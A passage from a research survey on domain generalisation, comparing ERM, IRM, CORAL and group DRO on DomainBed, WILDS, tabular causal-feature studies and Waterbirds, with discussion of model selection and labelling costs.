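| Coloured digits | link between colour and label | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rotated digits | angle of rotation | 6 | 5 | 4 |
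| VLCS | the collection a photo comes from | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| PACS | art, cartoon, photo or sketch | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product picture or photo | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DomainNet | six styles, including clip art and sketches | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The last column follows from Rosenfeld and colleagues' result that IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions. Three training environments would therefore allow at most two spurious dimensions, and photos of dogs surely differ from sketches of dogs in more than two ways.

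Other results require fewer environments. ISR-Mean can find one spurious direction per class for each environment after the first, or up to 14 for the seven classes of PACS and 1,380 for the 345 classes of DomainNet. ISR-Cov needs only two environments. But both results assume that the inputs are linear mixtures of the features, which pixels are not. Recovering each latent variable separately would take far more environments than these datasets have. Even with a linear mixture and a hard intervention on one variable at a time, three environments are enough for only two latent variables.

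### Thirteen alternatives to ERM

For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. They ran the whole study three times and trained 58,000 models. On the five datasets of real images, every algorithm started from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify the photos in ImageNet, a large collection.

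The table gives the test accuracy in per cent when the researchers chose the settings on spare data from the training environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
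| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

CORAL had the highest average accuracy of the fourteen algorithms, 0.9 points above ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no algorithm's improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they conclude that none beats ERM by more than one point. Nearly every algorithm scores the same on the two datasets of digits, which reduces CORAL's average lead. On the five datasets of real images, CORAL leads by 1.3 points, which is still small.

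IRM's deficit comes almost entirely from DomainNet. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.6% for IRM and 70.9% for ERM.

CORAL's first place is weak support for the theory that matching feature distributions requires fewer environments than IRM, because MMD, DANN and CDANN also match feature distributions and all three did worse than ERM on average.

ERM also slightly beat the best results in earlier papers, averaging 81.9% over four datasets against 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. Part of the reason is that some of those papers used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy on the real images by about five points, several times the gain from any of the special algorithms.

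The near-tie is limited evidence about whether the algorithms' principles are sound, because most of the algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, for example when the penalty is close to zero. Careful tuning should therefore bring them close to ERM either way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that their negative result holds only for the datasets, networks and settings they tried. They doubt that the datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons.

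### Choosing settings without data from the target

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher chooses between settings by checking them on spare data from the distribution that the model will face. In domain generalisation there are no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three substitutes:

- **Training-environment validation** sets aside some data from every training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
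- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains on all but one of the training environments, checks the result on the one left out, and does this for each in turn. The researcher then retrains on all of them with the winning settings.
- **Test-environment validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy in the test environment itself. The researchers call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

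The two legitimate selection rules can favour a spurious feature. In the three-variable example, the noise of the spurious feature X2 has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in B. Suppose a learner must choose between ERM and the causal rule, whose error is 1 in every environment. On held-out data from A and B, ERM's pooled rule has an average error of 0.71, so the learner picks ERM.

Leaving one environment out for validation makes the choice closer. ERM trained on A has an error of 1.25 in B, and ERM trained on B has an error of 0.68 in A. The average is 0.97, so the learner still picks ERM. If the noise in B had variance 9 instead of 4, the two errors would be 2.5 and 0.82, and the learner would correctly pick the causal rule. Leave-one-out validation can therefore detect a spurious feature only if the training environments differ enough.

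This is the average accuracy in per cent over all seven datasets under each rule:

| Algorithm | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out validation | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

The model-selection rule affects accuracy more than the algorithm does. ERM's accuracy varies by 5.5 points between rules, while the largest lead any algorithm has over ERM under the same rule is 1.8 points. CORAL has this lead under leave-one-out validation, which contradicts the study's claim that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule. The lead is weak evidence for CORAL, though, because almost two thirds of it comes from Terra Incognita and the coloured digits, where scores varied a good deal between repetitions.

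Leave-one-out validation gives the worst results for every algorithm in the table, although it resembles the real task most closely. One likely reason is that the networks used to choose hyperparameters are trained on one fewer environment than the final network, for example two instead of three.

IRM's success on the coloured digits depends on the model-selection rule. With training-environment validation, IRM's accuracy in the environment where colour points to the wrong label was 10.2%, about what a classifier using only colour would get. With test-environment validation, IRM's average over the three environments was 67.7%, ten points above ERM. IRM can find a good predictor there, but a researcher without test data cannot identify it.

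In the first version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) say that choosing an algorithm's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They argue that an algorithm is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings, because any such rule relies on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. Training-environment validation, for example, relies on their being similar. A classic theorem supports this method by bounding the error in a new environment by the training error plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. But *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) found that this theory does not tightly explain how well ERM models do in new environments.

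Even researchers who follow DomainBed's protocol may use test data indirectly. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the test environment can leak in through the range of settings a researcher chooses to search. It recommends testing each trained model in several new environments instead of one, since settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit all.

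### From five hospitals to 120,084 molecular scaffolds

If invariance methods fail on DomainBed because it has too few environments, they should do better on datasets with hundreds. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and photos from different wildlife cameras. They chose settings on a separate group of environments, which keeps test data out of the choice but leaves fewer environments for training and testing.

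The table shows six of the datasets. The scores are percentages, but only scores in the same row are comparable because the measure differs between rows. The environment counts include environments used for validation and testing. A scaffold is the core structure that a group of molecules shares.

| Dataset | Environments | Examples per environment | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 91,000 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
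| Genetic changes in cell images | 51 experimental batches | 2,500 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| Animals in camera photos | 323 cameras | 630 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Ratings of product reviews | 2,586 reviewers | 210 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Code completion | 8,421 code repositories | 18 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| Properties of molecules | 120,084 scaffolds | 4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |

IRM did worse than ERM in every row, and the gap did not shrink steadily as the number of environments grew. CORAL came out ahead only on the camera photos. On the tissue slides, the scores varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. ERM did not do well either, scoring 31.0 on photos from new cameras and 47.0 on photos from the cameras it had trained on.

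The datasets differ in much more than the number of environments, so comparing them is not a clean test of the theory. One problem is that the theoretical counts assume unlimited data in each environment, but the datasets with the most environments have the least data in each (third column). Four molecules are too few to tell whether the relation between a feature and the target is different for their scaffold. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) studies this trade-off in theory. The number of samples needed per environment falls linearly as environments are added, but only down to a minimum that remains even with infinitely many environments.

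On one dataset, in which the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, all three alternatives beat ERM. Accuracy for the demographic group on which the model does worst was 56.0% with ERM, 65.6% with CORAL, 66.3% with IRM and 70.0% with Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment. However, the groups in the test were also in the training data, so this was not generalisation to new environments. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their versions of these methods showing the network more examples from the rarer group, which is unrelated to invariance.

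### More environments with the same amount of data

Adding an environment usually adds data, and more data would help any learner. To measure the effect of the environments themselves, a researcher has to hold the total number of examples fixed.

*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) varies the number of training environments on VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita while keeping the total number of training images about equal. The researchers trained on either 60% of the images from each of three environments or a larger share from each of two. Average accuracy in the remaining environment was 66.5% with three training environments and 57.4% with two. This nine-point drop is far larger than the differences between algorithms in DomainBed. Part of the drop may be specific to this method, which trains extra classifiers for each environment, because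 with two environments each has only one.

Ordinary training (ERM) also benefits from more environments. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) started with a single training environment and added others one at a time, discarding images at random to keep the training set the same size. Test accuracy rose with the number of environments, even when the new ones looked quite different from the test environment.

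Several other experiments are harder to interpret because they let the amount of data grow with the number of environments. *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that every method it tested became markedly less accurate as the number of training environments fell, and that ERM was competitive when there were three. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compares one, two, three and six training environments on PACS, Office-Home and a set of digits. The gap between test error and training error generally shrank as environments were added, but it fluctuated when the test images were the photos in PACS, and the number of environments made less difference for the clip art in Office-Home. Some of the six environments were also artificial, made by blending the styles of existing ones. A smaller gap need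 not mean higher test accuracy, since a network that has to fit more environments may just make more errors in training.

Adding environments can also make a method perform worse. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) found that this happened to some methods when environments from DomainNet were added, and that the choice of environments affected accuracy even when their number stayed the same. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that, with the coloured digits, adding an environment in which colour usually matched the label barely improved accuracy where the link was reversed, while adding one in which colour usually indicated the wrong label improved it greatly.

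With enough varied training environments, special algorithms may not improve on ordinary training. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (2018) introduced a method that alters training examples to imitate new environments. The method's advantage over ordinary training was largest with 40 training environments. With more than 1,000, ordinary training reached 88.3% accuracy and the method gave no gain.

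### Larger pretrained networks

Accuracy on DomainBed's datasets has risen a lot since 2021, mainly because researchers now start from larger networks pretrained on more images. ERM with ResNet-50 scored 46.1% on Terra Incognita. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a copy of a public leaderboard, lists scores between about 61% and 70% on the same dataset. The highest, 69.6%, comes from CORAL on a newer network combined with UniDG, which also adjusts the network to the unlabelled test images and so is not domain generalisation by the strict definition.

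Several entries use the same network, RegNetY-16GF, so they can be roughly compared. An ensemble of ERM models, each with weights averaged over the course of training, scored 61.1%. Two specialised methods, MIRO and GMDG, scored 64.3% and 65.0% when combined with another form of weight averaging, but GMDG scored only 60.7% without it. All four results are within about four points of each other, while the ERM ensemble is 15 points above the ERM of 2021. However, the scores come from three papers that may have chosen their settings differently, which is the kind of inconsistency DomainBed was meant to remove.

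Pretraining also makes it unclear whether a test environment is new to the network. A network pretrained on millions of images from the web has probably seen sketches and clip art. The problem already existed in 2021, when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which consists of photos. ERM's accuracy on PACS was 97.2% when photos were the test environment, compared with 84.7% for art, 80.8% for cartoons and 79.3% for sketches. Pretraining may explain this gap, though photos may also just be easier to classify. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* therefore recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels.

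*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) examines the source of recent gains by dividing DomainBed's test images according to how closely the pretrained model already associated each image with its class name. Recent methods did very well on images with a close association, but every method did poorly on the rest. How well the model had learned its pretraining images explained performance better than whether those images looked similar to the test images. Much of the progress since 2021 therefore seems to come from pretraining, with comparatively little from learning from the differences between training environments.

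### Can these benchmarks expose spurious features?

ERM's strong results could mean that invariance methods don't work, or that the datasets don't contain the problem these methods are supposed to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that in all of their datasets except the coloured digits, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of DomainBed and the satellite images in WILDS, whose test images are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse any spurious correlation.

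The fullest version of this argument concerns a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which a model's accuracy in new environments rises almost linearly with its accuracy in the training environments. Earlier research had found this pattern on several benchmarks, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues recount in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare and that improving ordinary accuracy is enough.

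Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. If models that exploit every correlation in the training data also do best in the test, the test does not penalise reliance on spurious features, so the benchmark cannot measure robustness to them. In the three-variable example, a benchmark whose test environment had a noise variance of 3 would rank ERM's pooled rule above the causal rule in both training and test, and would not show how badly the pooled rule does when the variance is 100.

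According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is informative only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier in the new environment. When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets, most still showed "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training environments also tended to have higher accuracy in the new one.

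Chest X-rays show what such benchmarks can miss. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will be accurate on similar data but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

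This argument risks being circular, because a researcher who keeps only the datasets on which higher training accuracy goes with lower test accuracy has selected the datasets on which ERM does badly. That selection leaves open how common such shifts are in practice. Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each field to choose shifts that do occur.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that the problem also exists inside ordinary benchmarks. They searched the test sets for groups of images on which models with higher training accuracy do worse, and found coherent groups that sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Because the method looks for such groups, finding a few small ones would prove little, but groups this large are harder to dismiss and suggest that the overall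 average can hide a real failure.

Even if the benchmarks are at fault, the methods may not work. The coloured digits do reverse a spurious correlation, and IRM still needed test data to beat ERM there. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result for clinical data to which the researchers had added spurious correlations. The methods clearly outperformed ERM only when the added correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the researchers reversed it. Even then, the methods were far less accurate than a model trained on the data without the added correlation.

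## Do predictors built on causal features transfer better? Sixteen tabular tasks

DomainBed tested algorithms that have to find invariant features in pixels, so its results don't show whether causal features would transfer well if the learner already had them. Tables of survey answers or medical records allow a more direct test, because their columns are named and a researcher can judge which ones cause the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using sixteen prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They report that predictors using every available column were more accurate than those using only the causal columns, both in the training environments and in new ones.

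### Sorting the columns

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark in which the training and test rows describe different groups of people or institutions. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and then defined three nested sets of features for each task:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
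- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them too.
- All features also include effects of the target, called anti-causal features, and columns with no clear causal link to it.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Body mass index, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people may change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and past strokes count as effects.

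This caution removed a lot of information. In the income task, the only features classed as causal are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are classed as only arguably causal, education because people need money to pay for college. The strictly causal predictor therefore lacks some of the most obvious causes of income.

The table shows three of the tasks, with approximate accuracy ranges taken from the study's plots. Each range runs from the weakest predictor shown to the one that uses all features.

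| Task | Training environments | New environment | Causal, arguably causal and all features | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | eight US census divisions | New England | 4, 15, 23 | 60% to 80% |
| Diabetes | white respondents | respondents of other races | 4, 17, 25 | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Unemployment | people with a high-school diploma | people without one | 11, 21, 26 | 95% to 96% |

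Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to withstand distribution shifts, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. On the eight tasks that had at least two training environments with enough data, they also trained methods that compare environments, including IRM and CORAL. They chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

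### What the sixteen tasks showed

Predictors that used all features had the highest accuracy in all sixteen tasks, in both the training environments and the new one, but only "up to error bars", so in some tasks they tied with other predictors. The choice of features changes accuracy by many percentage points in the income task, but in the diabetes task, even predicting the same outcome for everyone comes within about a point of the best accuracy.

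The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, the strictly causal predictors did little more than predict the more common answer. Much of the gap between "all" and "causal" may therefore come from discarding likely causes, and the arguably causal set is the fairer test of the theory.

Using only causal features did not generally reduce the loss of accuracy in a new environment. Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features in seven tasks, and the drop was indistinguishable between all features and arguably causal features in fifteen. Causal features had a clear advantage only in predicting hospital deaths, where the predictor built on them just guessed the more common answer.

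However, the mix of cases also changes, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the relation between causes and target has changed. In the income task, always guessing the more common answer is 7.7 points less accurate in New England than in the training divisions.

In five tasks, some columns were clearly effects of the target. Adding these columns to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five, even though the columns alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments and, in two tasks, did extremely badly in the new one.

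Algorithms did not select better features than the researchers did. On the eight tasks with several training environments, IRM and four other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returned any causes for only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt report a result.

They also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain the outcome, by changing one feature at a time and by testing 500 random subsets in each of fourteen tasks. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

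### Why extra features can help even if the theory is right

The theoretical case for causal predictors is a worst-case guarantee. If Y's equation stays the same and the learner has measured all of Y's direct causes, no predictor has a lower maximum error over all possible interventions on the features than the best one built on those causes. But these interventions can be of any size, and most new environments are much milder than the worst case.

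Suppose a disease affects half of the patients at every clinic. At every clinic, a risk factor that helps cause the disease is present in 70% of patients with the disease and 30% of the others. The disease also raises a blood marker, which at the training clinics is high in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. If the risk factor and the marker are independent given disease status, the best rule for the training clinics follows the marker whenever the two disagree, so it is right 90% of the time there.

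Suppose ten new clinics use the rule. At nine, the marker is slightly less reliable, agreeing with the disease in 85% of patients. At the tenth, patients with the disease already take a drug that lowers the marker, so the marker carries no information.

| | Risk factor alone (%) | Both features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training clinics | 70 | 90 |
| Each of nine new clinics | 70 | 85 |
| Tenth new clinic | 70 | 50 |
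| Average over the new clinics | 70 | 81.5 |

The causal rule never loses accuracy, and at the tenth clinic it is 20 points more accurate than the rule that uses the marker. On average, though, the marker rule is 11.5 points more accurate, and it would remain ahead unless more than 43% of the new clinics were like the tenth.

A benchmark that tested on one of these clinics, chosen at random, would favour the marker nine times out of ten. Similarly, each of the sixteen tasks gives a single accuracy for the new environment, pooled across groups where that environment combines several, such as ten schools. The study is therefore good evidence about typical shifts, but it could easily miss a rare environment in which using all features fails.

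Nastl and Hardt simulated data with causes, effects, spurious features and hidden common causes, then shifted one kind of variable at a time by up to 10 times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all features worked best unless the shift affected only the effects of the target, and even then the causal features worked better only after a strong shift.

Such shifts do occur. Nastl and Hardt describe an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Asthma patients appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the predictions to send asthma patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive.

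Non-causal features can also be stable. If two regions differ only in how common each kind of person is, the most likely answer for each kind is the same in both, so the best classifier for one region is also the best for the other. Nastl and Hardt suggest this as a partial explanation, since standard models often come close to the best possible classifier on tables with few columns. In that case, there is no reason to discard a column just because it is not a cause.

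### Did the "causal" features stay stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks with the largest performance gaps between predictors built on causal features and those built on all features: income, public health insurance and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each column's relation to the target changes between environments. Many of the largest changes were in columns labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal columns.

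They conclude that the researchers either misclassified some features or were missing common causes of the features and the target. A third possibility is that some true causes look unstable because the plots show only one column at a time. This can happen when a cause's correlation with another cause differs between environments, as the correlation between education and age might.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the target depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. Using all the features worked better when the non-causal relations were the same in training and test, but the causal feature alone worked better when those relations reversed sign in the test. This confirms that causal features can transfer better, though it does not show how often such reversals occur in real data.

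The reply does not change the measured accuracies, so predictors using all features still did best on these tasks. But the study cannot show that invariant predictors transfer badly, because its causal features may not have been invariant. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Checking the assumptions beforehand would have required several training environments, which half the tasks did not have.

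### Hidden common causes

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the same results to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and whether a household receives food stamps. If the table has no column for policy, the relation between income and food stamps can differ from state to state. A column that carries information about the policy can then make predictions more stable, even if it isn't a cause of receiving food stamps.

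To test this idea, Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained five methods on TableShift tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. The table shows the average accuracy in new environments, in per cent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
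| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strictly causal features did worst with every method, which agrees with that part of the original finding. The evidence that using all features beats using only the arguably causal ones is much weaker. The advantage is only 0.3 points for XGBoost, the best method, and three of the five methods did slightly better with only the arguably causal features. The results are averages over random settings rather than tuned ones, so they are a poor guide to how well IRM or VREx can do.

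Reddy and colleagues then measured "sign consistency". Each time they moved to a larger set of features, they checked whether accuracy improved and whether other quantities moved in the direction their theory considers beneficial. One of these quantities is concept shift, which is how much the environment still reveals about the target once the features are known. For concept shift, the two checks agreed in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the method. For the information that the features give about the target within each environment, they agreed in 89% of cases with XGBoost and 64% to 78% with the other methods. This fits the idea that extra features help by accounting for differences between environments.

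The evidence for hidden common causes is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer them because every kind of shift they measured was present, but a change in Y's own equation could produce the same pattern, for example if states have different eligibility rules. The examples of possible hidden causes came from a language model, GPT-4o. Some of the measurements also cannot be right. Knowing the environment can reveal at most one bit about a yes-or-no target, yet their estimates of concept shift are about two bits in seven of the eight tasks. Sign consistency relies only on the direction of change, which may be more trustworthy than the size.

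Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They conclude that, when a hidden common cause shifts, a learner should maximise how informative the features are within each environment. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if the features are exactly as informative within environments, on average, as in the pooled data. This need not be true, because a feature that makes the target more likely in one environment and less likely by the same amount in another can be informative in both but useless in the pooled data.

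### The smallest set that makes the rest redundant

When the distribution does not shift, the best small set of predictors for Y is its Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. Under standard assumptions, the boundary consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so the direct causes alone are usually not the best predictors. In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the boundary contains both X1 and the spurious X2.

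*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restricting a model to the Markov boundary improves its predictions. On 3,450 synthetic tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples, restricting models to the true boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression and 24% for a neural network. The reduction was only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for the lasso, which already ignore many redundant features.

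Redundant columns increase prediction error because the learner has to estimate their weights from limited data. For ordinary linear regression with p features and n samples, estimation adds p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance to the average squared error. With 1,000 samples, this is about 25% of the noise variance for 200 features and 2% for 20. The income task has 23 features and more than a million training rows, so the same formula gives about 0.002%.

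In practice, the boundary is unknown and must be estimated. Wan and colleagues tried three algorithms for this, none of which could handle more than 200 features within their computing limits. At 200 features, ridge regression performed better with the features chosen by the most reliable algorithm than with the full set in 99% of tasks. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, did so in only 37%. Leaving out a feature in the boundary generally worsened predictions more than including one outside it.

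These results support Nastl and Hardt's finding that causes alone are not enough. Their advice to train on all available features also holds for tables with many rows and few columns, but it is less safe for wide tables with little data. The study does not test transfer, since the training and test data come from the same causal graph. In a new environment, the effects of Y that make the boundary informative may be the features that change.

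### Whether to pay for more environments

If the main goal is good average accuracy in environments like those already sampled, these studies give little reason to pay for data from more environments to isolate the causes. The money may be better spent on columns that explain why environments differ or, when the table is wide, on more rows.

An additional environment can still be useful as a test. In the clinic example, a randomly chosen new clinic has only a 10% chance of exposing the problem with the marker, so a buyer would need 29 such clinics for a 95% chance of including at least one where the marker fails. If the buyer suspects that treatment affects the marker, one clinic whose patients already take the drug is enough.

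Whether to use the marker depends on how much harm the failure would do. A health service that cares about the total number of correct diagnoses should keep the marker, because it gives higher average accuracy. If 50% accuracy at any clinic is unacceptable, the service should use the risk factor alone, or find out which clinics prescribe the drug before using the marker.

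## Waterbirds and the cost of labels and environments

A researcher who cannot get data from more places may still be able to expose a spurious feature by labelling each existing example with its nuisance factor, a property that should not affect the prediction, such as a photo's background. Each combination of class and nuisance factor is a group. A predictor that relies on the background will do badly in the groups where the background is unusual for the class.

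### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this approach, a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background.

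| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the 4,795 training images. A network that misclassified all 56 and no others would have an average accuracy of 98.8%, so researchers report worst-group accuracy instead. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, but it contains the same four groups, so the learner doesn't have to extrapolate to a new kind of image.

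Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error of the worst-performing group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's error is high. Each training image then changes the network in proportion to its group's weight, so every image needs a group label.

The labels alone are not enough, because a large network can memorise all 4,795 images, which leaves no training error to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limit how closely the network fits the data, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

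| Training procedure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits every image | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Best settings found in a search | 63.7 | 91.4 |

In the last row, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points but lowers average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Most of the gain comes from having the labels, since simply showing the network each group equally often raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%. On a language task, however, that simpler method did slightly worse than ERM, while group DRO did 11 points better.

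Even ERM's 63.7% depends on group labels, because the researchers used worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training.

### Tags add up, but groups multiply

Waterbirds hides the price of its labels, because the researchers chose each background themselves. With ordinary photos, someone has to look at every image.

The number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each nuisance factor, as *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) sets out. Two classes and k yes-or-no factors give 2^(k+1) groups, which is four for one factor, eight for two and 2,048 for ten.

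The work of tagging grows much more slowly than the number of groups. Ten factors require ten tags per image, or 47,950 for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. But 4,795 images spread over 2,048 groups leave only 2.3 per group on average. The rare groups would be empty, and more tagging would not fill them. If each factor took its unusual value in 5% of the images of a class, independently of the others, all ten would be unusual in about one image in ten trillion.

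In theory, adding groups also makes the optimisation harder. Sagawa and colleagues' bound on the remaining training error grows at least in proportion to the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Going from 4 groups to 2,048 therefore multiplies the steps needed for the same guarantee by more than 260,000. The result is an upper bound for convex losses, and neural networks may need far fewer steps.

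A researcher can sometimes avoid defining a group for every combination of label and attributes. In a task of classifying comments as toxic or non-toxic, Koh and colleagues define two groups for each of eight demographic identities, the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention it. This gives 16 overlapping groups instead of 512. However, a predictor could fail on comments that mention two particular identities together without doing badly in any of the 16 groups.

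The list of factors need not be exact either. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, with gender as the nuisance factor. They replaced the gender tag with one for wearing lipstick and added four unrelated tags, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender tag and 37.8% for ERM. But this dataset has 162,770 training images, or about 2,500 per group on average, and the list included a close substitute for gender. If the list had included nothing related to gender, group DRO would not have been set up to correct for it.

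### The price of another hospital

An environment label can be much easier to obtain than a group label. A hospital's records already include its name, and labelling them by hospital doesn't require knowing which nuisance factors differ between hospitals. If ten nuisance factors correspond to ten spurious dimensions, IRM needs more than ten environments, and the covariance method of Wang and colleagues needs two if its assumptions hold. Group DRO would have to handle 2,048 groups.

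Getting data from new environments is expensive, but once a researcher has records from several hospitals, labelling them by environment costs almost nothing. Researchers often call group and environment labels expensive but seldom publish prices, so a comparison in money has to use assumed figures. If tagging one factor in one image costs five cents, tagging ten factors in 4,795 images costs about $2,400. Ten additional hospitals would be cheaper only if each cost less than $240, which probably would not cover negotiating access. If each tag costs $5, because a radiologist has to look for chest tubes, the total is about $240,000, and the hospitals may be cheaper.

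Gene perturbation studies require many experiments and cells. The yeast study by Peters and colleagues used 1,479 samples from deletion strains, and the lung cancer dataset that Squires and colleagues used has 90,000 cells for ten mutations. If a theorem requires one intervention per latent variable, these requirements grow in proportion to the number of variables. Tagging existing cells cannot replace the experiments, because a tag does not show what a cell would have done without a particular gene.

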